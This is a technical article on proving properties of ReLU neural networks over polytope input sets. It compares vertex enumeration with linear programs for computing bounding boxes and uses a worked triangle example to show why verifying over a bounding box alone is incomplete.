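# Neural network verification over polytope input sets: bounding boxes and half-space constraints

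## Neural network verification over input sets that are not boxes

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this because it covers only finitely many inputs and the set usually contains infinitely many, so a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on an untested input. A proof matters most where the network controls something physical, such as a robot arm or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, and a single bad output can do damage.

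A verification problem consists of a network f, an input set I and an output set O. The claim to verify is that f(x) ∈ O for every x ∈ I. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon et al., 2020) puts the problem in this form and mentions two typical uses. For an image classifier, I may consist of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and O of all outputs in which the correct label has the highest score. For a controller, I is a range of physical states and O is the set of commands that respect a safety limit.

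Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to every resulting number z. The ReLUs make f piecewise linear; without them, f would be linear and its minimum over I would be easy to find. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero, so n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network.

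If O is the set of outputs y that satisfy several linear inequalities cᵢᵀy + dᵢ ≥ 0, it is enough to treat networks with a single output. Each inequality can be appended to the network as an extra linear layer, and the verifier then checks whether the new output gᵢ(x) = cᵢᵀf(x) + dᵢ is nonnegative on I, as in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023). *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) states the problem for a single-output network f as proving f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set, which means showing that the minimum of f there is at least zero. Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers compute a lower bound instead. A nonnegative bound proves the claim, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may be higher.

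A verifier is sound if the claim is true whenever the verifier returns "holds". A sound verifier is complete if it never returns "unknown" and is always right when it returns "violated". A counterexample, meaning an input in I whose output lies outside O, proves a violation. The field's annual competition puts heavy weight on soundness. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, and both techniques work most easily when the input set is a box.

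### Half-spaces, polytopes and boxes

A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality, aᵀx ≤ b. In the plane, it is everything on one side of a line, including the line itself. A polytope is a bounded intersection of finitely many half-spaces, such as a triangle or a cube.

A polytope has two standard representations. The H-representation lists its inequalities, usually stacked into one matrix inequality Ax ≤ b. The V-representation lists its vertices, and the polytope consists of all weighted averages of them. It is easy to check whether a point belongs to the polytope using the inequalities, and to minimize a linear function using the vertices, since the minimum always occurs at some vertex. Converting between the two can take a lot of computation because one list may be far longer than the other. For example, a cube in n dimensions has 2n inequalities and 2ⁿ vertices.

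A box is a polytope with sides parallel to the axes, so one interval per input describes it. A box with centre x̂ and radius εⱼ (half the interval's width) for each input j contains the points x that satisfy x̂ⱼ − εⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ x̂ⱼ + εⱼ for every j. The set of slightly altered photographs above is a box with the same radius for every pixel. A box cannot represent any relation between inputs, because each input can take any value in its interval regardless of the others' values.

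Of the eighteen methods that Liu and colleagues tabulated in 2020, fourteen take a box as their input set and only four take a general polytope. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) still describes box-shaped input domains as the usual assumption of the leading tools, and objects that the domains in control problems are rarely boxes.

### Where other input sets come from

One of their cases is a benchmark on spacecraft rendezvous, in which a craft approaches another and must keep its speed below 3.3 metres per minute. A limit on speed in the plane describes a disc of permitted velocities. A disc is not a polytope, so an octagon stands in for it, with eight inequalities aⱼᵀv ≤ 3.049. The number 3.049 is the distance from the centre to the sides of a regular octagon whose corners lie on the circle of radius 3.3, which means that a velocity inside the octagon certainly respects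 the limit. A second octagon restricts the position. Octagons of this kind serve as guards, conditions on the state that determine which mode of the control law applies. Together the two cut out a polytope in four dimensions, and its diagonal faces link one position coordinate to the other and one velocity coordinate to the other. The benchmark also excludes a small square around the dock. That leaves a hole, and a set with a hole is no polytope, so Yarbrough and colleagues divide the remainder into four convex pieces and verify each separately. (The controller in this benchmark is a classical linear one. The verifier bounds the resulting function just as it would bound a network.)

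Polytopes also arise from the networks themselves. A Lyapunov function certifies that a system is stable. It is a function V of the system's state that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) checks candidates for V that are ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron switches on or off across a hyperplane wᵀx + b = 0, and together these hyperplanes cut the state space into convex polytopes. No neuron switches inside a piece, so V is linear there and its gradient is constant. Checking the vertices is therefore enough to establish that V is positive on a piece, and the decrease condition involves only the system's dynamics and one fixed vector. But the hyperplanes depend on the trained weights, and nothing aligns them with the axes. The pieces can also be numerous. For a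 two-link robot arm, Yarbrough and colleagues use a Lyapunov network with three hidden layers of 14 neurons, which has 3,068 pieces.

In *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues study the simplex, the set of nonnegative inputs whose sum is at most 1. Some text classifiers have inputs of this kind because they represent a document by the share of each vocabulary word in it, and these shares sum to at most 1. A simplex can also describe an attack that may change many inputs, as long as the sizes of the changes sum to at most ε. If each of the m inputs has two nonnegative variables, one for an increase and one for a decrease, both measured in units of ε, then the 2m variables range over a simplex. Replacing the simplex with a box, the unit cube, would allow all the variables to reach 1 at once, and Singh and colleagues call this a much weaker constraint.

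Order relations have a similar effect. If two of a network's inputs are a day's lowest and highest temperatures, the lowest can never exceed the highest, so half of a box in which both range from 0 to 30 degrees represents days that cannot occur.

### Linear relaxation of a ReLU

A box input set helps a verifier compute its bounds. Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that never lies above it and one that never lies below it. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU, z, stays between l and u for all inputs in the set. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z, and if u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so only an unstable neuron, one with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation.

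The upper line comes from convexity. The graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises, so the straight segment between any two of its points lies on or above it. Over the interval from l to u the end points are (l, 0) and (u, u). The line through them has slope u/(u − l), and therefore

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for l ≤ z ≤ u.

The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Each neuron can have its own α, and α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find values that give a good final bound.

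For example, with l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). Its error is largest at z = 0, where the line is 0.75 and the ReLU is 0. In general, the largest error is −ul/(u − l), which is 1/3 for l = −0.5 and u = 1. The numbers l and u, called intermediate bounds, therefore control how tight the relaxation is.

A bound on the whole network follows by substitution from the output backwards. To bound f from below, the verifier replaces every ReLU that enters with a positive weight by its lower line and every ReLU that enters with a negative weight by its upper line. The last hidden layer's ReLUs are now gone, and a linear function of the preceding layer bounds the output. Repeating the step down to the input yields

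aᵀx + c ≤ f(x)

for every x in the set on which the intermediate bounds hold. Those bounds come from the same procedure, with a hidden neuron in the role of the output, so the verifier begins with the first hidden layer and moves forward one layer at a time. A loose bound early on loosens everything after it.

### Concretization over a box

The expression aᵀx + c is still a function of the input. Concretization turns it into a number by taking its minimum over the input set (or its maximum, for an upper bound). Over a box with centre x̂ and radii ε, the answer is a formula that Zhou and colleagues use for every neuron of the network:

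min (aᵀx + c) = aᵀx̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ|εⱼ + c.

To derive the formula, we write each input as xⱼ = x̂ⱼ + εⱼtⱼ, where tⱼ runs from −1 to 1. The function becomes aᵀx̂ + c + Σⱼ aⱼεⱼtⱼ. Each tⱼ occurs in only one term, and in a box the tⱼ vary independently, so we can minimise each term separately. The smallest value of aⱼεⱼtⱼ is −|aⱼ|εⱼ, reached at tⱼ = −1 when aⱼ is positive and at tⱼ = 1 when it is negative. Adding these minima to aᵀx̂ + c gives the formula, and changing the minus sign in front of the sum to a plus gives the maximum.

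Boxes are convenient because a minimisation over n inputs splits into n minimisations over one input each, all with known answers. For a whole layer of neurons, the formula needs only a couple of matrix products, which a graphics processor can compute for a large batch of boxes in parallel.

A single inequality between inputs can make the box formula inexact. Take the function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 on the box with centre (1, 0) and radii 0.5 and 1. The formula gives a minimum of 2 − (1 + 3) + 1 = −1, at the corner (0.5, 1). Adding the constraint x₂ ≤ x₁ excludes that corner. Decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂ both still lower the function, but x₂ can no longer exceed x₁, and the minimum is now 0, at (1, 1). Minimising each coordinate separately cannot find this point. In general, finding the minimum over a polytope requires solving a linear program (LP), the problem of minimising or maximising a linear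 function under linear constraints. Liu and colleagues write the bounds of a neuron over a polytope as two LPs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. A single LP of moderate size takes little computation, but a verifier may need two for each of thousands of neurons, and then again for every part into which it divides the input set.

### Preimages, and branch and bound

The linear bound is also useful before concretization. The preimage of an output set O is the set of inputs that the network maps into O. Zhang and colleagues restrict the preimage to a box C over which they have linear bounds for the network. If g(x) ≥ aᵀx + c on C, then every x in C with aᵀx + c ≥ 0 has g(x) ≥ 0. These points form a polytope, the intersection of a half-space and the box, which lies entirely inside the set where g is nonnegative and is therefore an under-approximation of the preimage. A linear upper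 bound on g similarly gives an over-approximation, a set that contains the preimage.

In their example, a small network assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots. Over the quarter that belongs to the first lot, the first lot's score minus the second's is at least −3.79x₁ + x₂ + 2.65. At (0, 0) this bound equals 2.65, so the first lot certainly outscores the second there. At (1, 0) it equals −1.14, so the bound doesn't determine which of the two scores higher.

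In these terms, f maps I into O exactly when I lies inside the preimage of O. An under-approximation of the preimage that contains I proves this, and a point of I outside an over-approximation disproves it. When the claim is false, the fraction of I's volume that an under-approximation covers is still a guaranteed lower bound on the fraction of I that f maps into O.

When the bounds are too loose for a verdict, verifiers use branch and bound. They split the input set in two and compute new bounds for each part. A part with a nonnegative lower bound is verified, a counterexample in any part refutes the whole claim, and undecided parts are split again. The split can halve one side of a box, which usually narrows the intermediate bounds. It can also separate the inputs that switch a chosen neuron on from those that switch it off. The neuron's ReLU is then exactly linear on each part, and once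 every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the relaxation has no error. Zhang and colleagues base their proof of completeness on this fact. The drawback is the number of parts, since halving a box once along each of d inputs already produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes. If the input set is a polytope inside a box, some parts may contain no point of the polytope, and a verifier that checks for such parts can discard them.

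### A triangle and one ReLU

Two inputs and a single ReLU make a case that is small enough to settle by hand and still shows the difficulty. Let the input polytope be the triangle

I = {x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1},

which is the simplex of Singh and colleagues in two dimensions. Its H-representation has three inequalities and its V-representation three vertices, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network computes

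z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(z),

and the claim is that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in I.

The claim is true. On the triangle, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 1, so z lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The neuron is therefore unstable, and ReLU(z) takes values from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting these from 0.6 gives values of f between 0.1 and 0.6. The minimum of 0.1 occurs along the whole slanted edge of the triangle, where x₁ + x₂ = 1, for example at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).

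Over the whole plane, f is nonnegative exactly where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.1, so the preimage of the nonnegative outputs is a half-space whose boundary is parallel to the triangle's slanted edge and just outside it. The proof that f is at least 0.1 on the triangle uses only one of the triangle's three inequalities, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which a box cannot express.

A verifier built for boxes can still handle an input polytope I that is not a box. It can work with a box C that contains I, because any bound that holds on C also holds on I. The inequalities of I can then be added back in the description of the preimage, the computation of the bounds, the splitting, or an exact solver that accepts them as constraints. Zhang and colleagues compute the box from the vertices of I and then add the inequalities of I to every polytope they construct. Yarbrough and colleagues also start with a bounding box, but they add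 the inequalities at the last concretization, where they replace the box formula with an LP.

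## Computing the bounding box of a polytope

The bounding box C of an input polytope I = {x : Ax ≤ b} is the smallest box that contains it. If the network has d inputs, C consists of d intervals [Lⱼ, Uⱼ], where Lⱼ is the smallest value of xⱼ on I and Uⱼ is the largest. Since xⱼ reaches both values on I, a narrower interval would exclude part of I. A larger box would still be sound but would loosen the bounds on the network.

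Finding these numbers can require combining inequalities. In the triangle, for example, x₁ ≤ 1 follows from x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. A verifier can find such limits by listing the vertices of I or by solving 2d linear programs.

### From the vertices

Zhang and colleagues convert I from inequalities to its V-representation, the list of its vertices, and then take the minimum and maximum of each coordinate over the list. The result is exact because every point of I is a weighted average of the vertices, so each of its coordinates lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate among the vertices. Over the triangle's three vertices, both coordinates range from 0 to 1, so C is the unit square.

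Nearly all the computation goes into finding the vertices. In d dimensions, a vertex is a point of the polytope that is the only solution to some d of the inequalities treated as equations. Such a set of d inequalities is called a basis. The triangle has three inequalities, so there are three pairs to try, and each gives a vertex. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical as the dimension grows. A 20-dimensional cube has 40 inequalities, and there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of them, of which only 1,048,576 give a vertex.

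Pivoting methods avoid most of these combinations by moving from one vertex to its neighbours. In *mplrs*, Avis and Jordan (2015) describe the best-known of these methods, Avis and Fukuda's reverse search, which builds on the simplex method for linear programs. The simplex method starts at a vertex and pivots, swapping one inequality of the basis for another, to reach a neighbouring vertex with a better objective value. It repeats this until no neighbour is better. If a fixed rule chooses each pivot, exactly one path leads from each vertex to the optimum, and these paths form a tree rooted at the optimum. Reverse search starts at the root and follows the paths backwards. At each vertex it tries every pivot and accepts a neighbour only if the simplex rule would pivot from that neighbour back to the current vertex.

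On the triangle, suppose the objective is to minimise x₁ + 2x₂ and the rule is to move to the neighbour with the lowest value. The root is (0, 0). The rule leads there from both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the search accepts both neighbours. At (1, 0) it also tries (0, 1), but rejects it because the rule leads from (0, 1) to the root, not to (1, 0). Each vertex therefore appears once, and the algorithm does not have to store the ones it has already found. This suits a bounding box, because the verifier can compare each new vertex with the 2d limits found so far and then discard it.

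Reverse search slows down when more than d inequalities hold with equality at the same vertex, a condition called degeneracy. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 to the triangle leaves the set unchanged, but three lines now meet at (1, 0), and any two of them form a basis for it. The search moves between bases, so it can reach the same vertex many times. Avis's program lrs reduces the repetition with a pivot rule that has the same effect as shifting the inequalities slightly, but a very degenerate polytope can still take a long time. On one of Avis and Jordan's test cases, which has 15 dimensions, 368 inequalities and only 32 vertices, lrs went through 4.8 billion bases and ran for about 20 days.

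The double description method instead adds the half-spaces one at a time and keeps a complete list of vertices at every stage. *Attempting the impossible* (2024) explains the method for cones, where edges take the place of vertices. When the algorithm adds a half-space, it keeps the current vertices that lie inside it or on its boundary and deletes the rest. It then adds a new vertex wherever the boundary crosses an edge between a vertex inside and a vertex outside. For the triangle, the inequalities x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 leave a quadrant with one vertex, (0, 0), and two edges that run to infinity. Adding x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 cuts those edges at the other two vertices, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

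The algorithm has to check that the two vertices share an edge. For example, adding x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 to the unit square removes the corner (1, 1). The two edges at that corner cross the new boundary at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are the new vertices. The diagonal from (1, 1) to (0, 0) also crosses the boundary, at (0.75, 0.75), but this point is halfway between the new vertices, so it is not a vertex. Without the check, such extra points would accumulate with every half-space. *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* (2018) uses a test for adjacent rays of a cone for the same reason.

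Even with the check, the intermediate lists can become very long, because the intermediate polytopes may have exponentially more vertices than the final one (Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub, *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, 2026). The method must also hold each list in memory, which *Optimizing the double description method for normal surface enumeration* (2008) calls a critical weakness.

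Neither method is always faster. Avis and Jordan compared lrs with several double description programs, including one from the Parma Polyhedra Library, which Zhang and colleagues use to build their polytopes. On a distorted, nondegenerate 22-dimensional cube with 4,194,304 vertices, lrs took 200 seconds and used 6 megabytes of memory, while the Parma program took more than four days and used about 32 gigabytes. On a highly degenerate polytope with 5,040 vertices, however, the Parma program took 477 seconds and lrs took 9,040.

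### From linear programs

The second way to compute the box does not use a vertex list. For each input j, the verifier solves

Lⱼ = min xⱼ subject to Ax ≤ b,

Uⱼ = max xⱼ subject to Ax ≤ b.

Each coordinate is a linear function, so minimizing and maximizing it over the polytope are both linear programs (LPs), and computing the bounding box in d dimensions takes 2d LPs. The simplex method visits some of the polytope's vertices to find each optimum, but it need not visit the rest.

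Computing the triangle's bounding box takes four LPs. The maximum of x₁ is 1, at (1, 0), and the maximum of x₂ is 1, at (0, 1). Both minima are 0, so the box is again the unit square.

Every one of these limits comes with a short proof. Adding x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives x₁ ≤ 1, which confirms that the solver did not miss a larger value. In general, let y be a vector of nonnegative multipliers, one for each inequality, such that Aᵀy = eⱼ, where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding them up yields

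xⱼ = yᵀAx ≤ bᵀy for every x in I.

LP duality guarantees that the best choice of y makes bᵀy equal to Uⱼ whenever this maximum exists. Solvers normally return these multipliers together with the solution, and checking them takes little more than one matrix-vector product. If the solver stops early, any multipliers that satisfy the conditions still give a valid limit. The box may then be larger than necessary, but it contains I. (On a computer, the limits also need rounding outwards.)

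A vertex list is harder to check. Fast programs that use floating-point arithmetic can miss a vertex. The box may then be too small, and a proof over it would cover only part of I. *Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) enumerated the vertices of more than 150,000 small polytopes. The fast program Qhull computed each list, an exact test checked that it was complete, and a slower program in rational arithmetic took over whenever something failed. Allamigeon and colleagues check completeness with a program that they largely verified in the proof assistant Rocq. Their check typically runs between 1.5 and more than 5 times faster than the enumeration itself. It is an open question whether every complete list has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time.

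The LPs have the same constraints and differ only in the objective, so the solver can start each one from the optimum of the last. It can skip an LP if a point it has already found attains a bound set by one of the inequalities. In the triangle, the two maximisations find the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (0, 1) has x₁ = 0, and the triangle requires x₁ ≥ 0, so the minimum L₁ is 0. Similarly, (1, 0) shows that L₂ = 0. If the verifier already has a box around I, it can also shrink that box by applying a closed formula to one inequality at a time, but the result may be larger than the bounding box when a bound depends on several inequalities together.

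### How the costs compare

The number of LPs depends only on the number of inputs, whereas the number of vertices can vary enormously for polytopes with the same numbers of inputs and inequalities. McMullen's upper bound theorem gives the maximum. A polytope in d dimensions with m inequalities has at most

f(m, d) = B(m − ⌊(d + 1)/2⌋, m − d) + B(m − ⌊(d + 2)/2⌋, m − d)

vertices, where B(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of n and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the triangle, m = 3 and d = 2, and the formula gives B(2, 1) + B(1, 1) = 3. In the plane the maximum is always m, and in three dimensions it is 2m − 4, so vertex lists stay short there. With 20 inputs and 40 inequalities the maximum is 40,060,020, and Avis and Jordan note that some polytope reaches the maximum for every m and d. They also give a minimum for this case, assuming that none of the 40 inequalities is superfluous,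 and it is only 22 vertices.

| Polytope | Inputs | Inequalities | Vertices | LPs for the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Two octagons (spacecraft rendezvous) | 4 | 16 | 64 | 8 |
| Simplex | 20 | 21 | 21 | 40 |
| Cube | 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| Most vertices possible with 40 inequalities | 20 | 40 | 40,060,020 | 40 |
| Cross-polytope | 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 40 |

In the spacecraft polytope, each of the 8 corners of the position octagon pairs with each of the 8 corners of the velocity octagon, giving 64 vertices, and either method would compute the box almost instantly. The two methods differ most clearly on the cube. Its box is obvious, but a rotated or sheared cube has just as many vertices and a box that we can't read off. Real problems can also have many vertices but few inequalities. One of Avis and Jordan's polytopes, from materials science, has 60 dimensions,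 only 71 inequalities and more than three million vertices. Listing the vertices took lrs about six hours, while computing the bounding box takes 120 LPs.

The cross-polytope is the set of points whose coordinates have absolute values that sum to at most 1. In d dimensions, it has 2d vertices, two on each axis, and 2ᵈ inequalities, one for each combination of signs. For d = 20, if the user supplies the vertices, the box follows immediately from 40 points. If the user supplies the inequalities, each of the 40 LPs has more than a million constraints. Enumerating the vertices from the inequalities is also hard, because each vertex lies on half of the facets, which makes the polytope extremely degenerate. A better option is to describe the set with two nonnegative variables per input, as in the attack model above. This takes 41 inequalities, and the verifier then minimises and maximises the difference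 between the two variables for each input.

The 2d LPs also have better worst-case complexity than vertex enumeration. Any LP can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its description, whereas vertex enumeration may take exponential time just to write down the output. A fairer test for vertex enumeration is whether it can run in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. Kaibel and Pfetsch report in *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* that it can for any fixed number of dimensions, for simple polytopes, where exactly d facets meet at every vertex, and for simplicial polytopes, where every facet is a simplex. The answer for general polytopes was unknown, and *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023) still describes the question as open. The same paper notes that the problem is NP-hard for polyhedra that may be unbounded.

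The length of the vertex list is also hard to predict. Kaibel and Pfetsch report that counting the vertices is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Even deciding whether there are at least k vertices is NP-hard. A verifier that enumerates vertices can set a limit on their number and switch to LPs if the enumeration exceeds it.

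Solving LPs can still take too much computation. *PREMAP* (2024), the later version of Zhang and colleagues' method, rejects recomputing the bounds of N neurons with 2N LPs after a split for this reason. The LPs for the bounding box take much less computation because they contain only the inputs and none of the network's neurons, and the verifier solves them once, before it begins to split. An image with 784 pixels requires 1,568 LPs.

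### When a vertex list is worth having

Zhang and colleagues defend their choice by saying that finding the vertices takes no more computation than finding the exact volume of the polytope. This makes sense for their problem, which is to prove that f maps at least a given proportion of I into O. Their algorithm computes the exact volume of I in its first line and the bounding box in its second, and they cite Quickhull for both. Computing the exact volume is #P-hard in general. In a fixed dimension, the standard approach, as Kaibel and Pfetsch outline it, is to find all the vertices, cut the polytope into simplices, and add up their volumes. A program that works this way already has the vertices, so finding the bounding box takes almost no extra computation.

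The remark is too strong as a statement about all polytopes. A counterexample is the sheared cube {x : −1 ≤ Mx ≤ 1}, where M is an invertible d × d matrix and the inequalities apply to each entry of Mx. It has 2ᵈ vertices, but its volume is 2ᵈ/|det M|, which takes about d³ operations to compute. For 20 inputs, computing the volume takes a few thousand operations, while the vertex list has over a million entries.

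More importantly, the comparison with volume is irrelevant when the verifier doesn't need the volume. To prove that f(x) ∈ O for every x in I, the verifier needs an enclosing box and the inequalities, and the LPs provide the box in less worst-case time. They have the same advantage when an estimate of the volume is enough. PREMAP estimates the volume of I but still computes the box from the vertices. Kaibel and Pfetsch cite a randomised algorithm that approximates the volume to any chosen relative accuracy in polynomial time, with a probability of success of at least 3/4. Since the volume can in principle be estimated that quickly, vertex enumeration could become the slowest step, and solving 2d LPs would be the natural replacement.

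There is another good reason to list the vertices. The minimum of a linear function over I always occurs at a vertex, so once the list v¹, …, vᵏ is available,

min (aᵀx + c) over I = min (aᵀvⁱ + c) over i = 1, …, k.

Evaluating linear bounds at the polytope's vertices concretizes them exactly, without an LP. In the triangle, the neuron's input z is −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 at the three vertices, so its exact bounds are −0.5 and 0.5. For a layer of 1,000 neurons with linear bounds over the spacecraft polytope, each set of bounds takes 64 vertices × 4 inputs × 1,000 neurons, or 256,000 multiplications, which a graphics processor does in one matrix product. The alternative is to solve one LP per bound.

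The advantage disappears as the list grows. For the 20-dimensional cube, evaluating one linear function at every vertex takes about 21 million multiplications, while the box formula takes about 20. Splitting I also changes the vertices, so the verifier has to update the list for every part, which takes one step of the double description method for each new half-space. A vertex list is therefore most useful for input sets with few dimensions, and for sets such as the simplex that have few vertices in any dimension.

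### Unbounded, empty, flat and redundant descriptions

People usually write the inequalities by hand or generate them with a program, and either way can introduce errors. Computing the bounding box reveals some of these errors, but the two methods of computing it don't detect the same ones.

Without the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the triangle becomes a quadrant, which is unbounded and has a single vertex at (0, 0). A program that takes the minimum and maximum over the vertices would return a box containing only that point, and a proof over this box would not cover the rest of the quadrant. The program must therefore also check for edges that run to infinity. With LPs the mistake is obvious, since the solver reports that x₁ has no maximum. Conversely, if I is nonempty and all 2d LPs have finite answers, then I is bounded.

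The verifier can also test boundedness separately, which Kaibel and Pfetsch note takes only Gaussian elimination and one LP. A nonempty set I is unbounded exactly when some direction v ≠ 0 satisfies Av ≤ 0, because moving along v then never violates an inequality. Gaussian elimination shows whether the columns of A are linearly dependent. If they are, some v ≠ 0 has Av = 0 and the set is unbounded. If they are independent, the verifier can minimise the sum of the entries of Av subject to −1 ≤ Av ≤ 0 in every entry. The minimum is zero exactly when the set is bounded.

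If the set is empty, the first LP is infeasible, and again there is a short proof. For example, adding the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 to the triangle contradicts x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and summing the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1. In general, the solver finds nonnegative multipliers y with Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy < 0. Catching this case is important because every claim about an empty set is trivially true. An empty vertex list proves that I is empty only if I is known to be bounded, since a half-plane, for example, has no vertices either.

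A set is flat, meaning it has fewer dimensions than there are inputs, when some of its inequalities together force an equality. For example, the word shares in a text classifier's input sum to exactly 1, rather than at most 1, if the vocabulary contains every word of the document. In two dimensions, this set is the slanted edge of the triangle. Its bounding box is the unit square, the same as for the whole triangle. Flatness can be detected from the box only when Lⱼ = Uⱼ for some input, meaning that input is constant. In one of Zhang and colleagues' aircraft examples, the intruder's climb rate is constant, so the set has no volume in four dimensions, and a proportion of its volume is meaningful only over the other three inputs.

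One more LP can detect both flat and empty sets. Provided that no row of A is zero, maximise t subject to

aᵢᵀx + t ≤ bᵢ for every inequality i, and t ≤ 1.

The number t is the room a point x leaves in its tightest inequality. If the maximum t is positive, some point satisfies every inequality strictly, and I has full dimension. If it is zero, I is flat, and if it is negative, I is empty. For the triangle, the maximum is t = 1/3, at the point (1/3, 1/3). Adding x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 leaves only the slanted edge and gives t = 0, while adding x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 instead gives t = −0.5. To find which inequalities are really equalities, the verifier can minimise aᵢᵀx over I for each i and check whether the minimum is bᵢ. Testing for flatness is simpler with a vertex list. The verifier subtracts one vertex from all the others and uses Gaussian elimination to find the rank of the differences, which is the dimension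 of I. But many enumeration programs assume that the set has full dimension, and the work on Borsuk numbers uses its slower exact program for flat polytopes.

Redundant inequalities do not change the bounding box, but they add constraints to every later LP and can make a vertex degenerate, as x₁ ≤ 1 did at (1, 0). The 2d LPs that compute the box do not identify them. To test an inequality aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ, the verifier maximises aᵢᵀx subject to all the other inequalities. The inequality is redundant if this maximum is at most bᵢ. For example, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 is redundant for the triangle because the maximum of x₁ + x₂ is 1.

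A verifier can find some redundant inequalities without solving an LP. The largest value of x₁ + x₂ on the unit square is 2, so the box alone implies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, and a verifier that keeps the box's intervals as constraints can drop this inequality. The inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 does not pass this test. If I has full dimension, a verifier can check both inequalities with a vertex list. Every facet then contains at least d vertices, so an inequality that holds with equality at fewer than d vertices is redundant. Verifiers should remove redundant inequalities one at a time and repeat the test after each removal. If the same inequality appears twice, each copy is redundant while the other is present, and removing both at once could enlarge I.

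## What verification over the bounding box alone can prove

The simplest way to verify a claim over an input polytope I is to compute its bounding box C, drop the inequalities, and run an ordinary verifier on C. A proof on C is also a proof for I, but a counterexample on C may say nothing about I:

- If f(x) ∈ O for every x in C, then f(x) ∈ O for every x in I, because I lies inside C.
- If f(x) ∉ O for some x in C, this x refutes the claim over I only if it also satisfies Ax ≤ b.

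The method is therefore sound as long as the verifier checks every counterexample against the inequalities, which takes one matrix-vector product. But it is incomplete, even with a verifier that is complete for boxes. Such a verifier must report "violated" if C contains any bad input, and it usually returns only one such input. If that input lies outside I, another may or may not lie inside I.

### The triangle inside its square

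In the running example, C is the unit square. On the square, x₁ + x₂ ranges from 0 to 2, so z ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the minimum of f is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, at (1, 1). The violation is real, since the network does output −0.9 at that point. But (1, 1) is outside the triangle, and f is at least 0.1 everywhere inside the triangle.

Tightening the relaxation or splitting the input set, the usual remedies when a proof fails, can't help here. A sound lower bound on C can't exceed the true minimum of −0.9, and linear relaxation already reaches this value. With l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the upper line for the ReLU is 0.75(z + 0.5) = 0.75(x₁ + x₂), and the minimum of 0.6 − 0.75(x₁ + x₂) over the square is −0.9, at (1, 1). If the verifier splits the square, some part still contains (1, 1), and the lower bound for that part is at most −0.9. A verifier that rejected (1, 1) as a counterexample but otherwise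 ignored the inequalities would keep splitting around that corner indefinitely.

Shrinking the box doesn't help at this point either, because C is already the smallest box around I. The relaxed clipping of Zhou and colleagues replaces a box and a linear constraint with the smallest box around the points that satisfy both, so it would leave C unchanged.

If the lower bound is negative but the verifier has found no counterexample in C, tighter bounds or more splitting may still prove the claim on C. Once the verifier finds a counterexample in C, it can prove the claim on the polytope only by using the inequalities.

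### How much of the box lies outside the polytope

Half of the unit square lies outside the triangle, and the excess is far larger for a simplex with more inputs. The d-dimensional simplex, where the inputs are nonnegative and sum to at most 1, fills only 1/d! of its bounding box, the unit cube. Let y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ + x₂, and so on up to yd = x₁ + … + xd. This change of variables preserves volume and turns the simplex into the set 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ … ≤ yd ≤ 1. The coordinates of a point in the cube can come in d! orders. By symmetry each order takes up the same volume, so the increasing order takes up 1/d! of the cube.

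The share is 1/2 for two inputs, 1/120 for five and 1/3,628,800 for ten. The same calculation applies to any network whose inputs must be in increasing order, such as a list of quantiles.

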